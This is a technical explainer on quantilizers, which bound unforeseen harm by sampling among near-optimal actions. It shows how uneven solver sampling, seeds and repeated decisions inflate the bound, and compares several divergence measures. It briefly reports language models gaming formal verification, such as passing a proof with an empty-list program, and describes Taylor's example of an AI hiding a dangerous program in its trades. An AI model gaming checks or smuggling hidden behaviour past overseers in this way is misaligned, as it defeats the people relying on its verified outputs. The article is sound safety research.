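# How uneven sampling of near-optimal solutions weakens a quantilizer's bound on harm

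## What does a quantilizer promise, and what does the promise assume?

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions that gives up some performance in exchange for a limit on unforeseen harm. It starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, ranks those actions by a stated objective, and picks one at random from the best few per cent. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market, with an objective that doesn't mention market crashes. If the most profitable strategy causes a crash, a maximizer picks that strategy. A quantilizer might pick it too, but only with a limited probability, which Taylor's result quantifies.

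That number depends on the random pick having the right probabilities. This is easy for a short list of actions, which can be sorted and cut before drawing from what remains. In scheduling, routing and other combinatorial problems, the list is too long to write out, so the pick is usually made by a search program that finds some good solutions far more readily than others. How much of the limit still holds depends on the details of the proof.

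### The rule and its bound

The trusted distribution, called the base distribution and written γ, gives each action x a probability γ(x). For example, MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The stated objective U(x) is the score the designers wrote down. The hidden cost c(x) is the harm that score leaves out, which is never negative and is unknown to the designers. A q-quantilizer samples an action from the base distribution restricted to its best fraction q, as ranked by U.

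*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a definition that also covers the action at the cut-off. Actions are ranked from best to worst, and their base probabilities are added up in that order until the total reaches or crosses q. Every action before that point gets probability γ(x)/q, the action at that point gets the remaining probability, and every action after it gets zero. For example, if q is 0.1, the best action has base probability 0.06 and the next has 0.08, then the best action gets 0.6 and the next gets the remaining 0.4. Dividing the second action's base probability by q would have given it 0.8.

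Actions with equal scores can be ranked in any order, so the definition doesn't settle which of them are included when a tie falls at the cutoff. Another convention divides the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. The choice matters in scheduling, where thousands of schedules may finish at the same minute. But under either convention, no action x gets a probability above γ(x)/q, and the proof uses no other property of the quantilizer.

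Write Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer selects x, and C(Q) and C(γ) for the expected hidden cost of a draw from each distribution. Then:

C(Q) = Σ Q(x) · c(x)

≤ Σ (γ(x)/q) · c(x), since Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q and c(x) ≥ 0

= C(γ)/q

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The rule is attractive because this bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. The bound follows from a cap on the ratio Q(x)/γ(x). The largest value of that ratio over all actions is the density ratio, and for an exact quantilizer it is at most 1/q. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this cap, and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions.

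MIRI presents the rule as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any action that clears some threshold. But a satisficing rule only determines which actions are acceptable, so an agent that always took the most harmful acceptable action would still comply. A quantilizer also fixes the probability of each action, and its bound on harm comes entirely from those probabilities.

### Why quantilize inside a verified model?

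A plan with a mathematical proof of safety may still need a quantilizer's bound on harm, because the proof holds only relative to a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that would supply such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The framework requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, over-approximating where feasible. If engineers achieved this, and the specification captured every harm, there would be no hidden harm left to bound. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that modelling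 assumptions may hold only part of the time, and that a formal proxy for harm can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy.

One of their replies is to include the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n, which is about 0.90 when ε is 0.001 and n is 100. This calculation is valid as long as ε holds for the plan that the search selects. But a search for high scores does not choose plans independently of the model's errors, because an error that makes a bad plan look good also raises its rank. Quantilizing is a way to limit the probability of choosing such plans without having to find the errors first.

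Software verification offers clear, real examples of incomplete specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs of correctness, includes a specification meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required that a number appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input and occurs once in the output. A language model submitted a useless program that always returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The proof was valid because both halves of the condition are false for every number when the output is empty, so the condition holds, and an empty list is trivially in order.

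*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specification writing directly and includes a case closer to optimization, in which the task was to find a rectangle that minimizes a given quantity. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that checked whether the side lengths were valid but omitted the minimization, so any valid rectangle would pass. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), a minority of the failed specifications would let a faulty program pass verification, but many of these followed the program's error instead of merely being too loose. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that followed the error and 12 that were merely too loose in one setting, and 21 and 13 in another. A specification written with a candidate solution in view can apparently end up allowing the specific error in that solution.

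The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, runs a programme on this sort of verification. The hope in its original plan was for a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Nora Ammann, now judges timely international consensus on that less likely and puts the effort into tools and societal resilience. She also writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The intended uses include balancing an energy grid and managing supply chains, where plans are typically found by optimizing over an enormous number of candidates.

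A feasible solution is a plan that satisfies every constraint in the formal model. A solver is a program that searches for the feasible solution with the best score. Checking every feasible solution would take far too long, so a solver usually eliminates large groups of them and uses rules of thumb to search the rest. A model gap is a difference between the formal model and the world that lets a harmful solution look acceptable. The solver has no information about model gaps, so it treats a schedule that breaks an unwritten constraint like any other feasible schedule.

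### A million schedules

Suppose a factory's formal model has 1,000,000 feasible schedules, and the stated objective is finishing time. The base distribution is uniform, so each schedule has probability 1/1,000,000. With q = 0.001, the near-optimal set is the 1,000 schedules with the best finishing times, and the exact quantilizer picks each of them with probability 1/1,000.

Now suppose no one told the modellers that two machines share a cooling circuit that cannot serve both at full load, so the model lacks this constraint. Exactly 100 of the feasible schedules run both machines at full load at the same time, and each of these does 1,000 units of damage that the model does not count. The other schedules do no such damage. Running both machines at once saves time, so the harmful schedules rank well, and 10 of them are in the near-optimal set.

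A random draw from the base picks a harmful schedule with probability 100/1,000,000, which gives an expected hidden cost of 0.1. The bound is 1/q times that, or 100. The exact quantilizer picks a harmful schedule with probability 10/1,000, so its expected hidden cost is 10. This is a tenth of the bound only because just 10 of the 100 harmful schedules happen to be near-optimal. If all 100 were, the expected cost would be exactly 100, so the bound has no slack in the worst case.

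An expected damage of 10 is an average over draws. The factory would see no damage 99 times in 100 and damage of 1,000 the other time. The bound also becomes uninformative if the factory sets q too low. At q = 0.0001 the bound is 1,000, which is the damage from picking a harmful schedule with certainty, so any method would satisfy it.

### What the bound takes for granted

The base distribution has to be good, and this is the assumption that requires the most trust. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, asks for a base from which one could draw many times without getting a bad output, and acknowledges that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. It suggests training a model on what humans do. The factory instead uses a uniform base, which is only as good as the claim that the formal model is right about nearly every schedule it allows. If the missing constraint affected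 a tenth of the feasible schedules instead of one in ten thousand, the base's expected cost would be 100 and the bound would be 100,000, a hundred times the cost of the worst schedule.

The base is also hard to test. If one schedule in ten thousand is harmful, an engineer who inspects 1,000 random schedules has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones. The engineer would have to inspect about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

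The guarantee holds however large the largest hidden cost is, provided that costs are never negative and their average under the base is finite. A comment under the same post is therefore wrong that the proof needs an upper limit on the cost, but it does have a practical point. If one schedule in a million has a cost of a billion, it adds 1,000 to the base's average, and no realistic number of harmless draws would rule such a schedule out.

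Carey shows that the bound depends on the requirement that hidden cost never be negative. He sets up what he calls a robust reward problem, in which true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it does not. The agent knows only that the implicit reward averages at least −k under the base, a condition Carey calls k-adequacy. He judges each strategy by the worst implicit reward consistent with that condition. If the implicit reward is never positive, it is the hidden cost with a minus sign, and Taylor's bound applies, so the expected hidden loss is at most k/q.

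If actions can instead carry hidden benefits of up to b, the guaranteed limit on the expected hidden loss becomes k/q + b(1−q)/q. For the factory, where k = 0.1, setting b = 1 raises the limit from 100 to 1,099. The limit rises because hidden benefits in the ordinary schedules can offset a great deal of harm in the near-optimal ones, keeping the base's average harm low. Idle time could plausibly provide such a benefit, since it absorbs delays and the fastest schedules have the least of it. Measuring harm from the best possible hidden benefit makes every cost non-negative again, but it leaves the larger limit unchanged because the base's average harm rises from k to k + b.

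If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, the guarantee fails for every strategy except drawing from the base itself. Any other strategy must pick some action more often than the base does and another less often. Carey's construction uses only these two actions, assigning a hidden harm to the first and a hidden benefit to the second, sized so that the base's average is zero. k-adequacy then holds, but the strategy's average is negative, and scaling up both quantities makes it arbitrarily bad. In the factory example, suppose one near-optimal schedule has a hidden reward of −1,000,000α and one schedule outside the near-optimal set has +1,000,000α, where α can be any positive number. The base's expected hidden reward is zero. The quantilizer never picks the beneficial schedule and picks the harmful one with probability 1/1,000, so its expected hidden reward is −1,000α.

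In the remaining case, where harms have a known limit and benefits do not, either plain maximization or plain imitation of the base gives a guarantee that no quantilizer in between can beat. Quantilizing is the right tool when hidden effects are mostly harms, rare under the base, and possibly very large. A missing safety constraint in a scheduling model fits that description fairly well. The modellers would do better to write missing benefits, such as idle time, into the objective, because quantilizing suits them poorly.

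Finally, actions have to be drawn from exactly the quantilizer's distribution. Carey notes that the guarantee applies only to that distribution, which his trained agents merely approximated. The match has to be exact because the proof uses the inequality Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q at every action that carries a hidden cost, and since nobody knows which actions those are, the inequality has to hold for all actions. A solver that returns some schedule from the best thousand respects the ranking, but its search determines how likely each schedule is, and those probabilities may not satisfy the inequality.

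## How does the bound change when the wrong distribution is sampled?

A solver that breaks the inequality Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q may still have some protection against hidden harm. The proof works for any probability distribution over actions, with 1/q replaced by whatever cap on Q(x)/γ(x) that distribution satisfies.

Write S(x) for the probability that a real sampler picks x, and R for its density ratio, the largest value of S(x)/γ(x). Putting R in place of 1/q in the proof gives:

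C(S) ≤ R · C(γ)

For any sampler other than the exact quantilizer, someone has to find out what R is.

### Why no smaller multiplier works

No proof can give a smaller factor than R without more information about the harm. Let x* be the action with the largest ratio S(x)/γ(x), and suppose that x* causes hidden harm of C/γ(x*) while every other action causes none. The expected harm is then C under the base distribution and S(x*) · C/γ(x*) = R · C under the sampler.

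Taylor uses this construction to show that quantilizers are optimal. If an agent must keep its expected cost within 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible cost function, it can't give any action x a probability above γ(x)/q, because that action might cause all of the harm. The agent then scores highest on the stated objective by giving the best action as much probability as this limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

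In the factory example, with its 1,000,000 feasible schedules and 1,000 near-optimal ones, suppose the solver returns one near-optimal schedule 5 per cent of the time and the other 999 equally often. The density ratio for that schedule is 0.05 divided by its base probability of 1/1,000,000, or 50,000. Expected damage under the base distribution is 0.1, so the bound is 50,000 times 0.1, or 5,000. The solver's expected damage would reach that bound if that schedule were the only harmful one and did 100,000 units of damage. In that case, the exact quantilizer's expected damage would be 100.

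The cooling-circuit problem is less extreme because the harm is spread over 100 schedules. If the favourite is one of the 10 harmful schedules that are near-optimal, expected damage rises from 10 to about 59. If the favourite is harmless, expected damage falls slightly, to about 9.5. A large R therefore shows how harmful the sampler could be, given what the factory knows, not that it is harmful.

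Carey proves a version of the converse that allows for hidden benefits of up to b. The sampler's expected hidden loss is then at most R · k + (R − 1) · b. With k = 0.1 and b = 1 as before, this limit is 1,099 for the exact quantilizer and 54,999 for the solver with a favourite.

His theorem also shows that no sampler with density ratio R can do better on the stated objective than a quantilizer with q = 1/R, which has the same worst case. For the solver with a favourite, that quantilizer would choose among the best 20 schedules. With uneven sampling, the factory therefore takes the risk of choosing among the best 20 but gets only roughly the finishing times of choosing among the best 1,000.

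The bound disappears if the sampler can pick an action to which the base gives zero probability. Such an action doesn't affect the base's average cost, so its hidden cost could be anything. A uniform base over feasible schedules avoids this problem as long as the solver returns only feasible schedules. A base that describes human schedulers may not, since a solver can produce a schedule that no human would write. If actions vary continuously and the base spreads its probability smoothly, every exact action has probability zero, so any rule that settles on a single action has no bound. Carey points out that this includes seemingly cautious rules that maximize a weighted sum of the objective and closeness to human behaviour.

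One of Carey's experiments comes close to this case. Human players controlled a simulated hopping robot with keys that applied a force of −1, 0 or +1 at each of three joints. He trained networks to predict the players' choices, but the resulting agents applied the average of the predicted forces, which could be a value such as 0.4 that no player could have produced. His 0.01-quantilizer still did substantially better than plain imitation on the robot's true performance. The theorem didn't imply this result, and it wouldn't have covered the task even with exact sampling, because the hidden rewards had no upper limit. Samplers without a guarantee can do well, but one has to test them to find out.

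### The oversampling factor

If a sampler stays inside the near-optimal set, it is natural to compare it with the exact quantilizer. The oversampling factor ρ is the largest value of S(x)/Q(x), and it separates the designers' choice of q from the unevenness of the search:

S(x)/γ(x) = (S(x)/Q(x)) · (Q(x)/γ(x)) ≤ ρ · (1/q)

So R is at most ρ/q. R equals ρ/q when the base distribution is uniform and the near-optimal set makes up exactly a fraction q of the actions. R can be smaller if the most oversampled action is at the cut-off, because the exact quantilizer may give that action a probability below γ(x)/q.

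An exact quantilizer has ρ = 1, and no sampler can have a lower value, because probabilities add up to one. At the other extreme, a program that always returns the same near-optimal solution gives it probability 1 where the exact quantilizer under a uniform base gives it 1/N. Its oversampling factor is N. For the factory:

| Sampler | ρ | Density ratio | Bound on expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
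| Exact quantilizer | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Uniform over 500 of the 1,000 near-optimal schedules | 2 | 2,000 | 200 |
| One schedule 5% of the time, the others evenly | 50 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Always the same schedule | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

If the factory knows that no schedule can do more than 1,000 units of damage, the last two bounds are useless.

A program that always returns the same schedule has the same density ratio as a maximizer, even if that schedule is only the 800th best. Choosing a good solution rather than the best one gives no protection unless the program also spreads its choices across solutions. MIRI makes the related point that maximizing can be an excellent way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize.

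When the base isn't uniform, the danger of always returning the same action x depends on how rarely the base would have picked it, because a program that does this has a density ratio of 1/γ(x). If human schedulers already use some standard schedule one day in 20, a program that returns it every day has a density ratio of only 20.

The factor ρ is the wrong measure for a sampler that sometimes returns solutions outside the near-optimal set. Q(x) is zero for those solutions, so ρ becomes infinite even though the density ratio may be modest. For example, a sampler that is uniform over the best 2,000 schedules is an exact 0.002-quantilizer, and its density ratio is 500, half that of the 0.001-quantilizer.

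### Why missed solutions don't matter

If a sampler reaches a fraction f of the near-optimal set and is uniform over that part, ρ is 1/f. Reaching half the set gives ρ = 2, whether the missing half contains 500 schedules or five trillion, and reaching only 1 per cent gives ρ = 100. The proof puts an upper limit on each schedule's probability but no lower limit. A schedule that the solver never returns can't do any damage, and missing it affects the bound only because its probability goes to other schedules.

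The solver that oversamples one schedule can return all 1,000 near-optimal schedules, yet its ρ is 50. Counting how many different good solutions a program can find is therefore a poor test of whether the bound holds. A better test is how many times more often the program returns its most oversampled solution than the exact quantilizer does. Measures that treat oversampling and undersampling alike, such as total variation distance, don't give this ratio.

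### Random seeds and human choices

S(x) describes the whole procedure for choosing a schedule, including the source of its random numbers. An ordinary pseudo-random generator computes all of a search program's random choices, even if there are thousands, from a starting number called the seed. If the factory always runs the program with the same seed on the same problem, and nothing else varies, the program always returns the same schedule, so its ρ is N.

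Drawing a fresh seed each time helps only if there are enough seeds. With m equally likely seeds, at least one schedule has probability 1/m or more, so ρ is at least N/m under a uniform base. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, which is plenty for 1,000 schedules, but combinatorial problems can have far larger near-optimal sets. If the set contains 10^15 schedules, ρ is at least 230,000, even if the program has no other bias.

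Human choices are also part of the procedure. Suppose a planner runs the program with 20 independent seeds and keeps the schedule she likes best. She can end up with schedule x only if at least one run returns it, and the probability of that is at most 20 · S(x). Her choice can therefore multiply ρ by up to 20.

Randomness can also even out the sampling. If a program can sample from only half of the near-optimal set at a time, but a fresh random draw decides which half, every schedule is equally likely overall, so ρ is 1.

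### Unevenness as extra selection

Taking logarithms turns ρ/q into the sum log2(1/q) + log2 ρ. Both terms measure selection in bits, where one bit halves a set of options. A 0.001-quantilizer uses about 10 bits. Always returning the same near-optimal schedule adds about 10 more, and the total of about 20 is enough to single out one schedule in a million. The solver that returns its most frequent schedule 5 per cent of the time adds 5.6 bits.

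LessWrong's *Quantilization* index lists a 2021 forum post that equates a quantilizer with an optimizer whose output is limited. The post argues that a quantilizer with q = 2^−n performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that must specify its strategy in n bits, to within a constant number of bits.

In a long list of random draws from the base, an entry from the best 2^−n of the base will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2^n entries. Writing down its position takes about n bits, so an optimizer with that many bits could have named it. Conversely, suppose the base generates strategies as random strings of instructions. A strategy with an n-bit description then makes up about 2^−n of the base, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must do at least as well as that strategy.

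The post's author saw this as a reason to give up on quantilizers, because MIRI's researchers had already judged restrictions on an AI's input and output unsatisfactory. That conclusion seems too strong, because what a few bits can do depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution imitates people, a 0.25-quantilizer amounts to a human imitator with two bits of steering.

An uneven solver adds log2 ρ bits of selection to the 10 bits that the designers chose, by setting q = 0.001, to improve the finishing time. The extra bits are an unintended result of the solver's search order and rules of thumb. They may be unrelated to harm, but the worst-case bound must allow for them favouring the most harmful schedule.

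### Repeated decisions

Small amounts of unevenness can compound when a factory needs a new schedule every day. If the sampler draws n schedules independently, the probability of any sequence is the product of the daily probabilities, so the density ratio for whole sequences can reach (ρ/q)^n.

This doesn't matter if hidden damage adds up from day to day, because the single-day bound then applies to each day's damage. Over 30 days, the expected damage is 3 for the base, at most 3,000 for the exact quantilizer, and at most 6,000 for a sampler with ρ = 2.

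Taylor gives an example of what can happen when costs don't add up. An agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform and q is 0.125. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are always between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair, it draws evenly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up an eighth of the possible pairs.

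Now suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, which happens one time in 64 under the base distribution. Quantilizing the games separately makes it happen every time, so the expected harm is 64 times the base's. Quantilizing the pair makes it happen one time in eight, so the expected harm is eight times the base's. The separate quantilizer scores higher on average (1.875 against 1.667), but with eight times the expected harm of the paired one. If an uneven sampler had ρ = 2 in each game, the worst-case multiplier for quantilizing separately would rise from 64 to 256.

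The factory would face the same problem if its cooling circuit failed only after two overloaded days in a row. Two independent draws from the base distribution overload it on both days with probability 1 in 100 million. The exact quantilizer picks an overloading schedule 1 per cent of the time, so two independent draws do it with probability 1 in 10,000. A solver that returns those schedules five times too often raises this to 1 in 400. If the factory instead drew one random seed and reused it on the second day for the same problem, each day's schedule would have the right probability on its own, but the two schedules would be identical, and the chance of two overloaded days would be 1 in 100.

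Taylor's stock-trading case is more extreme. Every minute an AI buys or sells one share, each with probability 1/2 under the base. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. An AI whose trades spelled out the code of a dangerous AI would never give any single trade more than twice its base probability. If costs were additive, its cost would be at most twice the base's. But the density ratio for the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000. Taylor notes that independent quantilization wouldn't produce this outcome, but argues that a designer who assumed additive costs would wrongly approve a policy that did.

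She left open whether some weaker assumption could permit independent quantilization and still rule out such a policy. One intermediate option is to assign a hidden amount of harm to each state of the system, where a state might be the number of days in a row that the cooling circuit has been overloaded. The expected total harm is then at most R times the base's, where R is now based on how often the sampler puts the system in each state relative to the base. This avoids a separate ratio for every possible sequence. But the modellers would have to know which parts of the factory's history matter, and in this example they didn't know about the cooling circuit.

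Without any such assumption, the factory has to divide one allowance among all its decisions. If it wants the density ratio for a 30-day sequence to stay below 1,000, the daily ratio can be at most the thirtieth root of 1,000, about 1.26. Even an exact quantilizer would then need a q of at least 0.79, so it could discard only the worst fifth of the schedules. If the oversampling factor were above 1.26 every day, no choice of q would guarantee that the factory stayed within the limit.

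## Which kinds of sampling error leave the bound standing?

To calculate ρ, the factory needs the probability of the schedule its sampler favours most, but few sampling programs come with a proof about individual schedules. Proofs more often limit an overall distance between the sampler's distribution S and the exact quantilizer's distribution Q. There are several such distances, and a sampler can look accurate by one of them and still have a very large ρ.

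### A sampler that is right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose exactly one of the factory's 1,000 near-optimal schedules is harmful. The sampler makes an exact draw in 99 per cent of runs, but in the other 1 per cent a fault makes it return the harmful schedule. The harmful schedule then has probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 instead of 0.001, so ρ is about 11. If that schedule does 100,000 units of damage, expected damage rises from 100 to about 1,100.

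The total variation distance between S and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here that event is picking the harmful schedule, and the difference is 0.00999. Someone who saw one schedule and had to guess which sampler produced it would be right at most 50.5 per cent of the time.

A sampler that is uniform over 990 of the 1,000 schedules has a total variation distance of 0.01, almost the same as the faulty sampler's, but its ρ is only 1.01. Total variation adds up the excess probability in the same way whether it all falls on one schedule, as with the faulty sampler, or is spread over 990.

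The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(S‖Q), is the average of log(S(x)/Q(x)) over draws from S. For the faulty sampler it is 0.01099 · ln 10.99 + 0.98901 · ln 0.99, or about 0.016 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (S(x)/Q(x) − 1)² over draws from Q, and squaring gives more weight to large ratios. The faulty sampler's values change as follows if the near-optimal set grows from 1,000 schedules to 2^40, or about a trillion:

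| Measure | 1,000 near-optimal schedules | 2^40 near-optimal schedules |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 11 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| χ² | 0.10 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| KL(S‖Q) | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| KL(Q‖S) | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The fault and the total variation distance are the same in both columns. But in the larger set, the exact quantilizer would almost never pick the harmful schedule, while the faulty sampler still picks it 1 per cent of the time.

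The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters too. KL(Q‖S) averages over draws from Q, so a schedule that is very unlikely under Q has almost no effect on it, however likely that schedule is under S. Training a network by maximum likelihood on examples drawn from Q reduces this version of the divergence, so a network could reach a nearly perfect training score and still have a ρ in the billions.

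### What each measure leaves of the bound

Multiplicative error is the simplest case. If S(x) ≤ (1+ε) · Q(x) for every action x, then ρ is at most 1+ε, so C(S) ≤ (1+ε) · C(Q) ≤ (1+ε) · C(γ)/q. A 10 per cent error raises the factory's bound from 100 to 110. The bound still assumes only that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is low.

With total variation δ, the difference in expected cost is the sum of (S(x) − Q(x)) · c(x). The positive differences add up to δ, so the sum is at most δ times the largest possible cost, c_max:

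C(S) ≤ C(Q) + δ · c_max

If the designers know that no schedule can do more than 1,000 units of damage, a δ of 0.01 adds at most 10 to the bound of 100. A multiplicative error of 10 per cent would add the same amount. This limit holds for a trillion near-optimal schedules as well as for a thousand. If the worst damage could be a billion, the same δ adds ten million. If nobody can name a maximum, total variation gives no bound on expected damage, and the designers can hardly name one for an unforeseen harm such as the stock-market crash.

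The chi-squared divergence needs something in between. Since S and Q both add up to 1, subtracting the constant C(Q) from every cost leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged:

C(S) − C(Q) = Σ Q(x) · (S(x)/Q(x) − 1) · (c(x) − C(Q))

≤ √(χ² · Var_Q(c))

The second line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and Var_Q(c) is the variance of the hidden cost under the exact quantilizer. For the faulty sampler with 1,000 schedules, the square root is 999, which gives a limit of 1,099. The two sides of the inequality are equal in this case because the sampler's error and the cost are concentrated on the same schedule. But the factory can't calculate the variance from the average cost. If a harm becomes a thousand times larger and a thousand times rarer, the average stays the same while the variance grows about a thousandfold.

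In these three results, an assumption about the average cost requires control of the largest ratio, an assumption about the average squared cost requires control of the average squared ratio, and an assumption about the largest cost requires only total variation. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note the second pairing in work on choosing among a language model's candidate answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assumed that the scoring model's errors have a small mean square under the base distribution. Their results depend on the average density ratio of the policy they compare against, which is 1 + χ². They also prove that every selection method has a case where it falls short of that policy by at least a quarter of √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error). Sriraman and Block argue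 that chi-squared enters only because of the squared-error assumption, and that there is no prior reason to prefer it.

Rényi divergences connect the average squared ratio to the largest one. In the form that cryptographers use, the divergence of order a, for a above 1, is

D_a = (Σ S(x)^a / Q(x)^(a−1))^(1/(a−1))

At order 2 this equals 1 + χ², and as a grows it approaches ρ. Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, state what it guarantees for a single event. For a set B of harmful actions, their inequality rearranges to

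S(B) ≤ (D_a · Q(B))^((a−1)/a)

This bound is a power law. Suppose D_a is 1.1 and the exact quantilizer causes harm once in a million draws. At order 2, the real sampler could cause harm once in about 950 draws, and at order 10, about four times in a million. For expected cost, Hölder's inequality gives the same expression with Q(B) replaced by the average of c^(a/(a−1)) under Q. The exponent a/(a−1) falls as a rises, so a higher order needs a weaker assumption about large costs.

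A divergence of finite order is useful when ρ is infinite but very large ratios are rare. For example, if two bell curves have equal width but slightly different centres, the ratio of the higher curve to the lower grows without limit towards the tails. Bai and colleagues note that the divergence of order 2, however, grows only as the exponential of the squared distance between the centres.

As the order falls to 1, the logarithm of D_a approaches KL(S‖Q), and the guarantee becomes much weaker. Grouping all actions into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence, so with s = S(B) and p = Q(B):

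KL(S‖Q) ≥ s · log(s/p) + (1−s) · log((1−s)/(1−p))

The terms in s and 1−s alone add up to at least −log 2, and the term −(1−s) · log(1−p) is never negative. Dropping it leaves KL(S‖Q) ≥ s · log(1/p) − log 2, or

S(B) ≤ (KL(S‖Q) + log 2) / log(1/Q(B))

If the divergence is 1 nat and the exact quantilizer causes a harm once in a million draws, the sampler could cause it in 12 per cent of draws. If the exact quantilizer caused the harm a million times less often, that figure would only halve. With 2^40 schedules, the faulty sampler has a divergence of just 0.22 nats but raises the probability of a harm from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, so the slow decline isn't an artefact of the proof.

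When the divergence is very small, the log 2 makes this formula looser than necessary, and Pinsker's inequality, S(B) ≤ Q(B) + √(KL/2), can give a tighter bound. For the faulty sampler with 1,000 schedules, Pinsker's inequality gives about 9 per cent and the logarithmic formula about 10, but with 2^40 schedules Pinsker's gives 33 per cent and the logarithmic formula about 3.

### The hockey-stick divergence

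A sampler might behave well in nearly all runs and badly in a few. The hockey-stick divergence describes this with two numbers. Choose a factor M of at least 1, cut every action's probability down to M times its target, and call the total amount removed δ:

δ = Σ max(0, S(x) − M · Q(x))

The hockey-stick divergence is named for the shape of its function, which is flat up to M and then rises in a straight line. For every set B, S(B) ≤ M · Q(B) + δ, and the expected hidden cost is at most M · C(Q) + δ · c_max. At M = 1, δ is the total variation distance. It falls to zero when M reaches ρ, so each value of M between 1 and ρ gives a different guarantee for the same sampler.

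For the faulty sampler with 1,000 schedules, δ falls from 0.010 at M = 1 to 0.006 at M = 5 and 0.001 at M = 10, and is zero from M = 11 on. With 2^40 schedules, raising M to a billion lowers δ only from 0.010 to 0.009. A larger M helps when the excess probability is spread over many solutions, but very little when it is concentrated on one solution in a huge set.

| Error measure | Limit on S(B), the probability of harm | Limit on expected hidden cost | What the factory must know about the cost under Q |
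|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative error ε | (1+ε) · Q(B) | (1+ε) · C(Q) | Its average |
| Rényi, finite order a | (D_a · Q(B))^((a−1)/a) | (D_a · average of c^(a/(a−1)))^((a−1)/a) | A higher moment |
| Chi-squared | Q(B) + √(χ² · Q(B)) | C(Q) + √(χ² · Var_Q(c)) | Its average and variance |
| KL(S‖Q) | (KL + log 2)/log(1/Q(B)) | C(Q) + c_max · √(KL/2) | Its average and maximum |
| Hockey-stick (M, δ) | M · Q(B) + δ | M · C(Q) + δ · c_max | Its average and maximum |
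| Total variation δ | Q(B) + δ | C(Q) + δ · c_max | Its average and maximum |

Sriraman and Block measure the hockey-stick divergence from the base distribution instead of from Q. They look for the policy that maximizes expected score minus a penalty equal to the divergence times the largest possible score. The solution is the base distribution restricted to its best fraction 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Penalizing violations of the cap on the density ratio therefore gives the same rule as imposing the cap as a strict condition, as Taylor did.

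They also give a practical version, which draws n actions from the base distribution, keeps the best n/M (rounded up) and returns one of those at random. They claim that its total variation distance from the exact quantilizer is at most 1/n, but this can't be right in general. With M = 1,000 and n = 1,000, the procedure returns the best of the 1,000 draws, and about 37 per cent of the time none of them is in the best thousandth of the base distribution. The distance is therefore at least about 0.37.

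The bound on harm still holds. An action x appears n · γ(x) times on average among the draws, and each draw has at most an M/n chance of being returned. The probability of returning x is therefore at most M · γ(x), which is exactly the cap for a quantilizer with q = 1/M. So a sampler at a total variation distance of 0.37 can keep the whole bound while one at 0.01 loses it. However, the procedure needs exact draws from the base distribution, which may be hard to get when the base is uniform over the feasible solutions of a difficult problem.

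### Converting total variation into multiplicative error

A sufficiently small total variation distance does limit ρ. No single action can exceed its target probability by more than δ, so S(x) ≤ Q(x) + δ. If Q is uniform over N near-optimal solutions, dividing by Q(x) = 1/N gives

ρ ≤ 1 + δN

The faulty sampler reaches this limit exactly, at 10.99 when δ = 0.00999 and N = 1,000. If the sampler sometimes leaves the near-optimal set, then by the same argument the density ratio under a uniform base is at most (1 + δN)/q. When Q isn't uniform, the smallest probability that Q gives to any solution in the set replaces 1/N.

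To keep ρ below 1.1, the factory needs δ ≤ 0.1/N, which is 10^−4 for 1,000 schedules and about 9 × 10^−14 for 2^40 schedules.

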